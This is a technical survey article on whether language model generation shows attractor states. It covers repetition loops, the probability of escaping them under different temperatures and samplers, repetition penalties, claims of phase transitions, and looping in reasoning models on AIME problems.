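# Evidence for attractor states in language model behavior

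## What would it mean for a language model to have an attractor?

A large language model is a computer program that takes in text and assigns a probability to every possible next piece of text. In many ordinary uses, its output becomes its next input, as when it extends or rewrites its own draft or answers a second copy of itself. When such a loop runs for long, the text often ends up in one of a few recurring patterns. A phrase repeats until the length limit, a sentence alternates between two wordings, or conversations that began on different subjects arrive at the same one. Researchers call these patterns attractors, a term from the mathematics of dynamical systems, though a pattern can recur without meeting the exact mathematical definition.

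### From a text to its next token

A model works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. The context is all the text available to the model when it chooses the next token: the instructions, the user's words and everything the model has produced so far. From the context the model computes a score for each token in the vocabulary, called a logit. A formula known as the softmax turns these scores into probabilities:

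p(i) = exp(z(i)/T) / Σ exp(z(j)/T)

Here z(i) is the logit of token i, the sum runs over every token j in the vocabulary, and T is the temperature, which controls how random the choice is. If the vocabulary had only three tokens, with logits 2, 1 and 0, their probabilities at T = 1 would be about 67, 24 and 9 percent. Lowering T to 0.5 raises the leading token to 87 percent, and raising T to 2 cuts it to 51 percent. As T approaches zero, the leading token's probability approaches 100 percent and the choice stops being random. Always choosing the most probable token is called greedy decoding.

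Farid points out in *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* (2026) that the softmax formula is the one physicists use for a system in contact with a heat bath, with the negative of the logit in place of energy. Temperature sets how often the text leaves its most likely path.

After the program draws a token, it adds it to the end of the context and repeats the whole computation on the longer text. The weights, the numbers that training adjusted, stay the same throughout. If a model is instead trained on its own output, its weights change from round to round. The fixed points in *Drift and selection in LLM text ecosystems* (2026) are therefore probability distributions that a round of retraining leaves unchanged.

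### States and the rules that move them

*Attractor and integrator networks in the brain* (Khona and Fiete, 2021) defines a dynamical system as a set of variables and all the rules that determine how they change over time. The system's state is the values of those variables at one moment.

For loops built on a language model, Kaplanski (2026), in *Perturbation Dose Responses in Recursive LLM Loops*, distinguishes the model, which generates text from the current state, from the update rule, which determines what the next state contains. The append rule adds the new output to the end of the old text, while the replace rule keeps only the new output. Ordinary generation is an append loop that adds one token per step, and a chat transcript is an append loop with speaker labels. Repeated paraphrasing is a replace loop, which Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Attractor Cycles in Large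 Language Models*, write as T(n+1) = P(T(n)), where T(n) is the text after n rounds and P is one paraphrase by the model. Because the update rule determines which earlier text can still influence the output, a claim that a model "has an attractor" is incomplete without the update rule.

The remaining terms are easiest to understand when the state is a single number. Under the rule x → 0.5x + 1, a state that starts at 0 moves to 1, 1.5, 1.75, 1.875 and so on towards 2. A state that starts at 10 moves to 6, 4, 3, 2.5 and also approaches 2, because each step halves the distance to 2. The value 2 is a fixed point, a state that the rule leaves unchanged. If a disturbance moves the state from 2 to 5, the next values are 3.5, 2.75 and 2.375, which approach 2 again.

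An attractor is a state, or set of states, that a system moves to from many starting points and returns to after a small disturbance. *Neural mechanisms underlying the temporal organization of naturalistic animal behavior* (2022) defines the term in nearly the same way for brain circuits. The starting points that lead to an attractor form its basin of attraction. For this rule, the basin includes every number.

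A fixed point need not be an attractor. The rule x → 2x − 2 also leaves 2 unchanged, but from 2.01 it goes to 2.02, 2.04 and 2.08 and keeps moving away. A repeating cycle need not be an attractor either. Under x → 4 − x, a start at 1 alternates between 1 and 3 forever, and a start at 0 alternates between 0 and 4. None of these pairs is an attractor, because a push moves the system to a different pair, where it stays.

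A repeating sequence that attracts nearby states is a limit cycle. The usual example is the logistic map, x → rx(1 − x), a simple model of population growth. With r = 3.2, a start at 0.5 gives 0.8, 0.512, 0.7995 and 0.5129, after which the values follow a 2-cycle, alternating between about 0.513 and 0.799. If we move the state from 0.513 to 0.55, the next values are 0.792, 0.527, 0.798 and 0.517, which return toward the same cycle.

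The same map has a fixed point at 0.6875, but it repels nearby points. The map's slope there is −1.2, so a small deviation grows by a fifth at every step. The slopes at the two points of the 2-cycle multiply to 0.16, so a small deviation shrinks to about a sixth of its size each time around the cycle. We can calculate the orbit from the formula and use the slopes along it to determine whether it is stable, without running the map.

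Language models usually generate text with some randomness, which changes what an attractor can be. Rossi, Budzinski and colleagues (2023), in *Dynamical properties and mechanisms of metastability*, explain the effect with a ball rolling in a landscape with two wells. Friction brings the ball to rest at the bottom of one well, and its starting position and speed determine which. If the ball is also kicked at random, it moves around the bottom of its well for a long time, until a chance series of kicks carries it over the hill between the wells. The well is then a metastable state, which holds the system for a long time but not forever.

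In text generation, the same weights and the same repeated phrase can produce a true trap under one decoding method and a metastable state under another. Chen and Wang (2026) prove in *When Do Repetition Loops Lock?* that sampling with temperature alone never makes the next repetition of a phrase certain, because every token keeps some probability. Greedy decoding can make it certain, as can top-p sampling, which discards the least probable tokens before the draw.

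### The context that never comes back

Ordinary generation does not fit these definitions because its state is the whole context, which grows with every token. A model that has just produced the same sentence for the tenth time is in a different state than it was after the ninth, and its probabilities for the next token may also differ. No state occurs twice, so there can be no fixed point or limit cycle in the strict sense. Farid concludes that statements about loops and attractors in generated text are about a projection of the state onto recent tokens.

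In the logistic map, the current value determines all later values. A summary of a language model's context, such as its last twenty tokens, does not, because two contexts can share those tokens but differ earlier on, and so give different probabilities for the next token. A run can therefore look settled in its recent tokens and still leave the pattern without any outside intervention.

The results also depend on the choice of summary. Kaplanski ran 30-step loops with OpenAI's gpt-4o-mini, kept only the last 12,000 characters as context, and injected outside text into the loop. One measurement was how often a run jumped to a new cluster of outputs and was still there at the end. The rate was about 16 percent when the summary was the last 4,000 characters, but reached 27 percent at the largest injection, 400 tokens, when the summary was only the final reply.

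Many studies summarize a text by its embedding, a list of numbers chosen so that similar texts lie close together. In *Geometric Dynamics of Agentic Loops in Large Language Models*, Tacheny (2025) groups consecutive steps of a run into a cluster if each text is similar to the one before and none lies far from the cluster's centre, allowing for short interruptions. The attractor is the cluster's centre. This definition is easy to compute but much weaker than the mathematical one. A single run that stays in one region satisfies it, regardless of what happens from other starting points or after a disturbance. Tacheny acknowledges that the definitions are operational and cover a finite number of steps, and that the embedding need not be the true state space of the process.

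A replace loop can return to an earlier state, because its state is a single text that the model can produce again. If the model decodes greedily and the text has a maximum length, repetition is certain, since there are finitely many texts and each has exactly one successor. In that case, the length of the cycle and the number of different starting texts that lead to it are more informative than the repetition itself.

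Generation with a fixed context window is another such case, if the loop drops the oldest token whenever a new one doesn't fit. In *Large Language Models as Markov Chains*, Zekri, Odonnat and colleagues (2024) model this as a Markov chain, a random process in which the next state depends only on the current one. The number of possible contexts is enormous but finite. They prove that the chain approaches a single stationary distribution, a fixed set of long-run frequencies for all contexts, whatever the prompt was.

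Strictly, the theorem rules out rival attractors in text sampled this way. Every starting point leads to the same long-run frequencies, so a pattern that persists in some runs but not others can only be metastable. In practice, this matters little because convergence can be so slow. Zekri and colleagues trained a toy model with a two-token vocabulary and a three-token window, giving 14 possible contexts. It reached the stationary distribution after 30 steps at temperature 2 and 300 steps at temperature 1, but had not reached it after a million steps at temperature 0.2. For GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, they estimated about 10^9632 possible transitions between contexts. Real runs end long before they could reach the stationary distribution, so a pattern that persists for the first few thousand tokens is worth studying even if it would eventually disappear.

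### Four tests

Neuroscientists can't write down the full state of the brain either, and they had to decide what would count as evidence for attractors in it. Khona and Fiete list three basic predictions: the circuit's activity should stay near a small set of states, it should return there after a perturbation, and the set should remain the same over time and across conditions, including after the removal of any input that could be holding the activity in place. They treat the first two predictions as necessary but not sufficient, because a simple input can confine a system that has no attractor of its own. An instruction that the model receives again at every step could have the same effect on text.

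Kaplanski takes a similar approach for language models, calling a pattern "attractor-like" only if it passes at least three of four criteria fixed in advance. One criterion is that the state just before the end of a run predicts the run's final cluster with at least 70 percent accuracy. A missing measurement normally counts as a failure. Even when a pattern passes all four criteria, Kaplanski does not claim that a classical attractor exists.

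The evidence on language models comes from very different experiments, and four tests of rising strength make it comparable:

1. Recurrence: the output, or a stated summary of it, keeps coming back. A single run can show this. The rule x → 4 − x passes too, so recurrence alone does not establish attraction.
2. Convergence: runs from different starting texts end in the same pattern. The starts have to differ in substance, and the experimenter has to consider whether a shared instruction, and not the loop, produced the agreement.
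3. Return: a settled run goes back to its pattern after a disturbance, such as a passage of foreign text. The comparison has to be with undisturbed runs, since random sampling alone sends some of those to different end states.
4. Computation: the researcher derives the orbit and its stability from the model itself, as the slopes do for the logistic map.

The return test means different things under the two update rules. In an append loop, the earlier text stays in the context alongside the foreign passage and can pull the output back. In a replace loop, if the experimenter replaces the model's output with the passage, the passage becomes the entire next state. As Kaplanski notes, this amounts to restarting the loop from a new text. An immediate change of state then results from the update rule, not from anything the model does.

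Farid's survey of about 200 papers marks each correspondence between a dynamical concept and a language model as proved, measured or conjectured. It lists limit cycles in text generation as measured, based on repetition loops and paraphrase cycles. But it lists the idea that some prompts lie inside the basin of a loop and others outside it as a conjecture.

The computation test needs a system simple enough to analyse. In *Chaos and bifurcations in continuous language-model feedback*, Jones (2026) holds the prompt fixed and feeds back a single vector in place of a chosen token. The vector is the average of all token embeddings, weighted by the model's latest token probabilities. In Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, the small chat model that Jones examines most closely, the state is always a list of 896 numbers. The update rule is smooth, so a computer can use its derivatives to find periodic orbits and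 check whether they attract. Jones proves that a few of them do. But Jones also states that ordinary sampled generation with a growing context is a different system, so the proofs are not direct evidence about text produced that way. The case for attractors in that text has to rest on recurrence, convergence and return.

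## Why does generated text get stuck repeating itself, and what gets it out?

The repetition loop is the best-measured candidate for an attractor in ordinary generated text. In *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019) studied these loops in GPT-2 Large, a 762-million-parameter model that OpenAI released in 2019. They gave it the openings of web documents, generated 5,000 passages of up to 200 tokens with each of several decoding methods, and counted how many passages ended with the same phrase at least three times in a row. About 74 percent did with greedy decoding, compared with 0.28 percent for text written by people.

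Greedy decoding picks one token at a time, so it can miss a passage that the model rates as more probable overall. Beam search reduces this problem by following several candidate continuations at once and returning the most probable, but it still looped in 29 percent of passages with 16 candidates. Holtzman and colleagues also compared perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing among at each step, and found 12.4 for human text and 1.5 for greedy text. So the loops are what the model rates as most probable, and human writing is much less predictable. The researchers conjecture that people avoid stating the obvious, and that a model trained to predict one word at a time has trouble capturing this.

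Sampling at random from the model's full distribution nearly eliminated the loops, with a repetition rate of 0.22 percent, but often produced incoherent text. The proposed compromise was nucleus sampling, now usually called top-p, which draws only from the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. At p = 0.95, the repetition rate was 0.36 percent, close to the human rate.

### Each repetition makes the next more likely

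Holtzman and colleagues noticed that the probability of a repeated phrase rises with each repetition, even when the phrase is a random string of tokens. Xu, Liu and colleagues measured this effect in *Learning to Break the Loop* (2022). In one example, they compared the probability of "oranges" after "I love" with its probability after "I love oranges. I love", then kept adding copies of the sentence. They did the same in a 750-million-parameter model with 1,000 sentences each from books, Wikipedia and random tokens, repeating each sentence 100 times.

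When a sentence had already appeared once, more than 90 percent of its token probabilities went up. They kept rising with further copies, then levelled off. Xu and colleagues call this self-reinforcement. It was stronger for sentences to which the model already gave high probability, which helps explain why greedy decoding, which produces such sentences, repeats itself most. The model can't simply have learned this from its training text, because consecutive repeated sentences make up only 0.02 percent of the Wikipedia corpus they used.

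Chen and Wang note that researchers usually attribute the copying inside the network to induction heads. An attention head is a component through which earlier tokens influence the prediction of the next one. An induction head is an attention head that finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and raises the probability of the token that followed it. At the second "love", it would make "oranges" more likely. This is useful in ordinary text, where names and set phrases recur. In a loop, each new copy adds another match, which would make the repetition reinforce itself. This explanation is plausible, but neither Xu and colleagues nor Chen and Wang disabled such heads to see whether the loops stopped.

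Loops depend on training and become more elaborate as the model learns the language. In *Phase transition in large language models and the criticality of natural languages*, Nakaishi, Nishikawa and Hukushima (2024) generated text from copies of Pythia-160M, a small open model, saved at different stages of its training. With random initial weights, the model produced no repetitive structure even at low temperature. Around training step 32, it wrote strings like "the the the". Later it repeated whole natural sentences, and from about step 1,000 (of 143,000) the repeats came in a growing variety of lengths.

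### The chance of leaving a loop

Self-reinforcement says that a loop gets harder to leave, but not how hard. Farid derives the answer from the softmax formula. As long as the sampler keeps choosing the loop's next token, the context contains no surprises: the number of completed cycles and the position within the cycle determine it, and therefore determine every logit. Take one position in the loop, and let Δ(y) be the logit of the loop token minus the logit of a rival token y. The softmax gives that rival a weight of exp(−Δ(y)/T) for every 1 that it gives the loop token. The chance of leaving at this position is then

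P(leave) = S / (1 + S), with S = Σ exp(−Δ(y)/T)

where the sum runs over all the rivals.

Suppose there is only one rival and the temperature is 0.5. With a gap of 0.36, S is exp(−0.72), or 0.49, and the chance of leaving is about 33 percent. With a gap of 3.63, S is exp(−7.26), or 0.0007, and the chance is about 0.07 percent. Widening the gap tenfold therefore cuts the chance of leaving by a factor of more than 400. Temperature matters just as much. At the wider gap, a temperature of 1 raises the chance to 2.6 percent, while a temperature of 0.25 lowers it to about one in two million.

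To complete a cycle, the text has to stay in the loop at every position, so the chance of surviving the cycle is the product of the chances of staying. At low temperature the weakest position dominates, and the formula simplifies to

P(leave during one cycle) ≈ m · exp(−Δmin/T)

where Δmin is the smallest gap anywhere in the cycle and m is the number of rivals that share it. If we plot the logarithm of this chance against 1/T, we get a straight line with slope −Δmin. Chemists know the relation as the Arrhenius law, which describes how the rate of a reaction depends on temperature and on the energy barrier that the molecules must cross. Farid accordingly calls the smallest gap the loop's barrier.

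### Loops in GPT-2 and Pythia

Farid had GPT-2 small and Pythia-160M each continue 40 short, neutral sentence openings for 320 tokens, using greedy decoding. In each model, 37 of the 40 runs ended in a loop. The loops were typically a sentence or two long, with a median period of 23 tokens in GPT-2 and 22 in Pythia. One GPT-2 run ended up repeating "He was a man of great wealth and power."

The median barrier in GPT-2 was 0.36 in the second cycle, 2.33 in the sixth and 3.63 in the twentieth. In Pythia it rose from 0.47 in the second cycle to 2.77 by the tenth. The barrier was higher in cycle six than in cycle two for all 36 GPT-2 loops that Farid could compare, and for 35 of 37 in Pythia. The worked example above used the GPT-2 medians, so it roughly shows how twenty cycles affect a loop. But it understates the chance of escape, because near a temperature of 0.5 many rivals contribute, not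 only the closest one.

Farid then fitted the straight line to the escape probabilities at low temperature. Its slope correlated with the measured barrier at 0.997 in both models. A high correlation was largely expected, because Farid computed the escape probabilities from the same stored logits that gave the barrier, and the law follows almost directly from the softmax. The agreement mainly shows that the low-temperature approximation holds for real loops. As a more independent check, Farid sampled 128 continuations from each of several loops and counted how many were still looping after one, two and four cycles. The counts matched the computed probabilities to within sampling error.

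In most loops (21 of 36 in GPT-2 and 26 of 37 in Pythia), a curve that levels off fit the barrier's growth better than a straight line or a logarithm did. The median ceiling was 4.2 in GPT-2 and 3.6 in Pythia, and the barrier approached it over three or four cycles.

The barrier seems to stop growing because the network's internal state nearly repeats from one cycle to the next. Farid compared the final hidden state, the list of numbers from which the model computes its logits, with its value one cycle earlier. In GPT-2 the median difference, relative to the size of the state, shrank from 0.51 in the first cycle to 0.013 in the twelfth. When the hidden states nearly repeat, the logits do too. The difference never reached zero, because the context was still getting longer. This is what one would expect near an attracting cycle, but Farid did not test whether the model returns to a running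 loop after foreign text is inserted.

The runs converge on repetition, but the phrase they repeat depends on the prompt. Since even random strings reinforce themselves, the number of possible loops must be enormous. Nakaishi and colleagues similarly found that, across many texts generated at low temperature, the number of distinct repetition frequencies kept growing as the texts got longer. They contrast this with the simple limit cycles of dynamical systems. Any single looping text was still regular. For example, one that repeated "The number of schools in the United States" had a clean period of nine grammatical tags.

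### Why the loops are metastable

Whether a loop can last forever depends on how its barrier grows. If the barrier rose by a fixed amount every cycle, the chance of leaving would shrink by a constant factor each time, for example from 10 percent to 1 percent to 0.1 percent and so on. Those chances add up to only about 11 percent, so roughly 89 percent of runs would never leave. Farid proves that such a loop has some probability of lasting forever at every temperature. If the barrier instead grew like the logarithm of the number of cycles, some runs would stay forever at temperatures below a threshold, but all of them would eventually leave at temperatures above it.

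If the barrier levels off instead, the chance of leaving the loop in each cycle never falls below some fixed positive value. The loop is then metastable, meaning that plain sampling at any positive temperature eventually leaves it. If the chance is 1 percent per cycle, 37 percent of runs are still in the loop after 100 cycles and 0.004 percent after 1,000.

Sooner or later may still be longer than anyone waits. Farid defines a half-survival temperature, at which a loop has an even chance of lasting N cycles. For a barrier that has levelled off at Δ∞, it is approximately

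T½ ≈ Δ∞ / ln(mN / ln 2)

This temperature falls slowly as the horizon grows, because N appears inside a logarithm. In GPT-2 the median fell from 0.67 for a single cycle to 0.40 for 1,024 cycles, and in Pythia-160M it fell from 0.62 to 0.37. For the long horizons, Farid assumed that the last recorded cycle would repeat unchanged. A claim that a loop "locks below 0.5" therefore means little without the length of the run.

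Farid repeated the analysis on four sizes of Pythia, which share their training data and its order, so that only size differs.

| Pythia model | Median barrier after levelling off | T½ for 16 cycles | T½ for 256 cycles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70M | 3.0 | 0.43 | 0.36 |
| 160M | 3.6 | 0.48 | 0.42 |
| 410M | 4.5 | 0.59 | 0.52 |
| 1B | 4.8 | 0.64 | 0.53 |

Larger models needed a higher sampling temperature to escape repetition loops. Greedy decoding looped on 33 to 37 of the 40 prompts at every model size, so the larger models were not clearly better at avoiding loops.

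All of these models are small and old by current standards, and a run of 320 tokens contains only about a dozen loops of median length. Chen and Wang partly checked whether newer models behave the same way by feeding up to 200 copies of a sentence to eleven instruction-tuned models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters, from the Qwen, Llama, Gemma, Phi and DeepSeek families. They tracked the log-odds of the loop token, which equals Farid's gap when there is a single rival token and the temperature is 1. The log-odds rose steeply over the first few copies, as in GPT-2, but in most models they then kept rising slowly instead of levelling off. After 200 copies, the median ranged from 6, or a probability of 99.75 percent, to 18, where the chance of any other token is about one in 65 million.

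This weakens the claim that barriers saturate within a few cycles, though probably not the conclusion about metastability. Farid points out that logits are bounded in practice, so the barrier can't grow without limit. A loop's stability is also limited by the position where the model is most likely to leave it. After 200 copies, the median chance of leaving during one more repetition was about 10 percent in Llama-3.2-3B and about one in 6,000 in Qwen3-8B. At those rates, a typical Llama loop would end within ten more repetitions, while a typical Qwen loop would outlast almost any practical length limit.

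### When the sampler closes the exit

The sampling discussed so far can pick any token, but most deployed systems exclude unlikely ones, and Chen and Wang work out how this affects a loop. Under top-p with a threshold above one half, a position locks, meaning that only the loop token can be sampled, exactly when that token's probability reaches the threshold. At p = 0.9, a loop token with probability 0.88 doesn't lock the position, because the sampler must include at least one more token to reach 0.9. At 0.92, the loop token is the only one included, and the 8 percent chance of sampling something else drops to zero. If every position of the phrase locks, in this repetition and all later ones, the loop continues with certainty.

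Top-p sampling thus helps prevent loops but makes them harder to escape. Xu and colleagues suggest that sampling helps prevent them because randomly chosen sentences are less probable to begin with, so self-reinforcement starts from a lower base. Once a loop has formed, truncation removes the unlikely token that would have ended it. Half of Chen and Wang's test sentences were locked at every position after between 5 and 71 repetitions, depending on the model. At p = 0.9, between 71 and 100 percent of the test phrases were locked throughout the last ten measured repetitions, compared with none when there was no truncation. Lowering the temperature makes escape even harder if the software applies it before truncation. At T = 0.7, a raw probability of 0.823 is enough to lock a position.

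In practice, a locked loop is hard to tell from a metastable one. Chen and Wang asked Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B for structured output such as tables, lists and JSON, prompting each model 360 times with a limit of 3,000 tokens. Under the developers' recommended settings, which truncate sampling, 59 of Qwen's outputs and 54 of Llama's looped until they reached the limit. No loop can lock at temperature 0.6 without truncation, but 53 of Qwen's outputs and 40 of Llama's still looped to the limit under those settings.

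Newer models still get stuck in loops, though how often depends heavily on the task. With the same recommended settings, Qwen3-4B looped in none of its outputs when prompted for ordinary prose and in 21 percent when prompted for structured output. For Llama, the rates were 7 and 16 percent. Larger models seem less likely to enter loops under sampling. On a shared set of prompts, a 35-billion-parameter Qwen model looped in 4.5 percent of outputs and Qwen3-4B in 15.6 percent. The larger model is also from a later generation, so size may not be the whole reason.

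### Between repetition and nonsense

If low temperature causes loops, raising it should help, but text becomes incoherent when the temperature is too high, and the range in between can be narrow.

Farid mapped repetition and incoherence by sampling three continuations of 200 tokens from each of the 40 prompts at twelve temperatures. A continuation counted as repetitive if it reused four-token sequences more often than 95 percent of human passages do. It counted as incoherent if a separate model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, assigned it a lower probability than it assigned 90 percent of human passages. The rest counted as coherent. The coherent share peaked at a temperature of 0.8, reaching 82 percent for GPT-2 and 71 percent for Pythia-160M. At 0.6 and at 0.9, it was below 25 percent for both models. For 2 of the 40 prompts in GPT-2 and 5 in Pythia, none of the twelve temperatures avoided both failures.

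These measures capture repetition and surprise but not whether the text makes sense, and a judge with half a billion parameters is crude. Still, moving the threshold for incoherence did not widen the window. The window was wider in the 410M and 1B Pythia models, where more than half of the continuations were coherent at temperatures from 0.7 to 0.9. A small reasoning model had a similar window, although at low temperature it rephrased itself instead of repeating exact text.

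Some physicists see the two failures as phases, like the ordered and disordered phases of a magnet. Nakaishi and colleagues sampled 10,000 texts from Pythia-160M at each temperature, without truncation, and replaced every word with its part of speech. They then measured how strongly a proper noun at one point in a text predicts proper nouns further on. At a temperature of 0.4, the correlation persisted at any distance, as it would in endlessly repeating text. At 1.6, it vanished quickly as the distance grew. Near 1, it decayed as a power law, slowly and without a characteristic distance, much as it does in natural language. They conclude that a genuine phase transition occurs at a temperature of about 1, and they found the same pattern in Pythia models of up to 2.8 billion parameters and in smaller models of five other languages.

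Other studies put the change at other temperatures. *Phase Transitions in the Output Distribution of Large Language Models* (2024) reports two changes, near 0.02 and near 0.5, and suggests that the second may be a gradual crossover. The second change also appeared in a toy model that drew each word independently, according to its overall frequency. *Phase Transitions in Large Language Models and the O(N) Model* (2025) examines Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters and describes the text below the transition as meaningful, not repetitive. Power laws may not need a special temperature. *Power-Law Correlations Without Apparent Temperature-Tuned Criticality in Fixed-Tree Hierarchical Languages* (2026) finds them in an artificial language with no apparent transition.

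The studies probably disagree partly because they measured different things over different lengths of text. Strictly, a phase transition is a claim about infinitely long texts. Nakaishi and colleagues acknowledge that some modern models rarely repeat themselves even well below the transition, and suggest that these models may start repeating only after more text than is generated in practice. That would fit the metastable picture, with coherent text as another metastable state, but it has not yet been measured. It seems safe to say that small models repeat at low temperature and ramble at high temperature. Whether a sharp boundary separates the two behaviors in current large models is an open question.

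### More noise does not help much

Farid's escape law suggests that keeping the temperature low and raising it only when the text is stuck is a better remedy than using a fixed temperature. Farid built three controllers for GPT-2 based on this idea.

Farid's simplest method detected a loop, calculated a temperature that would probably break it, and used that temperature for one cycle. At a base temperature of 0.3, this cut the share of outputs ending in an exact loop from 68 to 6 percent, but 94 percent of outputs were still repetitive. Another method deleted the loop back to its first token, banned that token at that position and sampled again. At a temperature of 0.5, it removed every exact loop, but 91 percent of outputs were still repetitive. The last method adjusted the temperature after every token, according to how repetitive and how surprising the recent text had been. It automatically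 found the middle of the temperature range that produces coherent text, but the share of its outputs that were coherent varied from 21 to 83 percent with the settings. Farid had tuned it by hand on three of the prompts. Excluding those prompts, its best result was 82 percent, the same as with a fixed temperature of 0.8.

Farid attributes the repetition to the context, whereas the controllers change only the randomness of sampling. A brief increase in temperature gets the text out of the loop once, but the earlier copies remain in the context and keep raising the probability of the same phrases. Deleting the loop changes the context but leaves the text that led into the loop, and the model soon generates a near-copy. This is also the closest these experiments come to testing whether text returns to its earlier state after a disturbance. The text rarely returned to the identical loop, but it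 mostly became repetitive again.

### Lowering the barrier

The alternative is to reduce the gap itself by subtracting a penalty from the logits of repeated tokens. Chen and Wang show that the result depends on whether the penalty keeps growing. A fixed penalty only raises the probability at which a loop locks. At p = 0.9, subtracting 1 from the loop token's logit raises that threshold from 0.9 to 0.961, and subtracting 3 raises it to 0.9945. Many loops reinforce themselves enough to pass it. A fixed penalty of 1 on every token already in the context left 77 to 100 percent of test phrases locked in ten of the eleven models. A penalty that grew with each use of a token, counted over the whole context, left none locked by the end.

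Growing penalties can fail in less obvious ways. DRY, a method popular among people who run models on their own computers, penalizes a token that would continue copying an earlier passage, and the penalty grows exponentially with the length of the copied passage. To protect formatting, however, DRY restarts its count of copied tokens at every line break, colon, quotation mark and asterisk, so the count stays low in a loop of short lines. With six tokens between such marks, the penalty can't exceed 4.3, and 61 percent of the phrases that had locked without DRY stayed locked. With eight, the penalty can reach 13.1, and 0.2 percent stayed locked. Structured output, where loops are most common, therefore gets the least protection.

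Chen and Wang count how often the same continuation has already followed the same 24 tokens, and triple the penalty with each recurrence, from 0.8 to 2.4, 7.2 and 21.6. In the earlier example, with one unpenalized rival, a gap of 3.63 and a temperature of 0.5, a penalty of 2.4 raises the chance of leaving the loop from 0.07 percent to about 8 percent, and a penalty of 7.2 makes the rival more likely than the repeated continuation. Of 1,800 structured outputs from five models, 319 looped to the length limit under the default settings and 150 did with DRY. When the count was added to DRY, none looped to the limit. Loops still started in 34 outputs, but they ended after a median of five or six repetitions in the two models for which Chen and Wang give the figure.

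Such penalties also do harm, because not all repetition is a fault. DRY lowered accuracy on two sets of mathematics problems by 2.5 to 14.2 percentage points, since derivations often reuse expressions. Using the count without DRY's length-based penalty restored accuracy to the default level, though one output in 1,800 looped to the limit. When users asked for a sentence or a chorus to appear several times word for word, DRY cut the success rate from above 90 percent to about 10 percent, and adding the count did not restore it. Farid tried a cruder penalty on GPT-2 that weakens every token already used, wherever it appeared. It removed the repetition but made 73 percent of the outputs incoherent.

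Xu and colleagues instead addressed the cause by continuing to train their model on artificial texts in which one sentence repeats until the context is full. The training objective rewards the model for giving each further copy a lower probability. They mixed these texts with normal ones so that the model could still learn to repeat names and phrases where appropriate. The resulting model looped much less and was no worse at predicting ordinary text. This kind of training changes the rule that generates the text, including the self-reinforcement that made the loops hard to leave.

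## Do reasoning models get stuck in the same way?

Reasoning models are language models trained to write long working notes, called a chain of thought, before they answer. The notes can run to tens of thousands of tokens, so a loop has more chances to start. If every token had a 1 in 100,000 chance of starting a lasting loop, about 0.3 percent of 300-token answers would end in one, compared with 26 percent of 30,000-token answers. The content of the notes probably matters too, because these models learn to go back over earlier material as they restate facts, backtrack and start again.

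Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, gave nine open reasoning models 60 problems from AIME, an American mathematics contest for high-school students. They sampled 20 responses per problem at each of six temperatures from 0 to 1, with a limit of 30,000 tokens. They counted a response as looping if it contained the same 30-token sequence at least 20 times. Every model looped at temperature 0.

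| Model | Responses that looped at temperature 0 |
|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 76% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 49% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 37% |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 54% |
| OpenThinker3-1.5B | 30% |
| OpenThinker3-7B | 10% |
| QwQ-32B | 4% |
| Phi-4-reasoning | 43% |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus | 45% |

The most informative comparison is between QwQ-32B and the OpenThinker3 models, which learned to reason by training on QwQ-32B's output. A model that had learned QwQ-32B's probabilities perfectly would loop no more often than QwQ-32B, but the smallest OpenThinker3 model looped in 30 percent of responses, compared with 4 percent for QwQ-32B. Pipis and colleagues conclude that errors in learning are a key cause of looping. Most of the models also looped more on hard problems, which is consistent with that conclusion. OpenThinker3-1.5B looped in 51 percent of responses to the 20 hardest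 problems and 13 percent of responses to the 20 easiest.

The Phi-4 models were an exception and looped more on easy problems. They often found the answer and then endlessly repeated that they would present it in plain text. So a loop doesn't always mean the problem was too hard.

### Two ways to stop making progress

In one AIME problem, twelve letters are sorted into six two-letter words, and the task is to find the probability that the alphabetically last word contains G. OpenThinker3-1.5B correctly counted the possible pairings, then repeatedly restated that each word is a pair of letters in alphabetical order. Pipis and colleagues cut the text just before the final loop and had both OpenThinker3-1.5B and its teacher model continue from there with greedy decoding. All five of the student's continuations looped, and none of the teacher's five did. Looping therefore depended on the model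 as well as the text.

They explain such loops with a calculation. Suppose that at some point the training text takes the correct next step with probability 0.7 and returns to an earlier step with probability 0.3. If the student can't tell the correct step from n − 1 plausible alternatives, it learns to divide the 0.7 evenly among the n candidates. With five candidates, each gets 0.14. Returning is easy to learn and keeps its 0.3, so it becomes the most probable single action, and greedy decoding chooses it every time. This happens with as few as three candidates, since 0.7/3 is about 0.23.

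To test this, they trained a small model from scratch to find its way through a graph, a network of points joined by links. The path from the start leads to a junction with five branches, and the hard step is choosing the one that ends at the goal. The training examples moved towards the goal with probability 0.7 and returned to the start with probability 0.3. With greedy decoding, the model mostly moved back and forth between the start and the junction. It reached the goal in 5.5 percent of cases, compared with the 20 percent expected from picking a branch at random. Shortening the branches made the choice easier to learn, and the loops disappeared.

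The second mechanism doesn't require a hard step. In another AIME problem, OpenThinker3-1.5B made a mistake about divisibility by 11, reached a contradiction, started again and made the same mistake. It repeated this cycle about six times before a different mistake took it out of the loop. Decoding was greedy, so the escape didn't come from random sampling. The context grew with each repetition, and eventually the most probable continuation changed.

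Pipis and colleagues reproduced this by changing the training examples so that they chose a branch at random, followed it to the end and started over if it was wrong. Each branch should then have a probability of 20 percent at every visit to the junction. The trained model's probabilities were slightly off in the same direction each time. The most likely branch stayed the same between consecutive visits 80 percent of the time, and the second most likely stayed the same 60 percent of the time. Greedy decoding never selects the second most likely branch, so the model wasn't merely copying its earlier choices. These small, persistent errors sent greedy decoding down the same branch about 12 times per run, and the model reached the goal in only 44 percent of cases.

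Whatever starts a loop, each repetition makes the next more likely, as in ordinary text. The graph experiments also suggest that this effect could come from rare loops in the training data. When one training example in a thousand was an endless loop between start and junction, the model's probability of going back rose towards 1 as a loop continued. Without those examples, it stayed roughly constant. Xu and colleagues had doubted that models learn the effect from their training text, where repeated sentences are rare. The graph experiments show that rare examples can be enough, but the comparison is loose because the looping examples were far more extreme than the repeats in Xu and colleagues' Wikipedia corpus and five times as common.

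### What a higher temperature repairs

Raising the temperature largely removed the loops on AIME, but the students' responses were still much longer than their teacher's.

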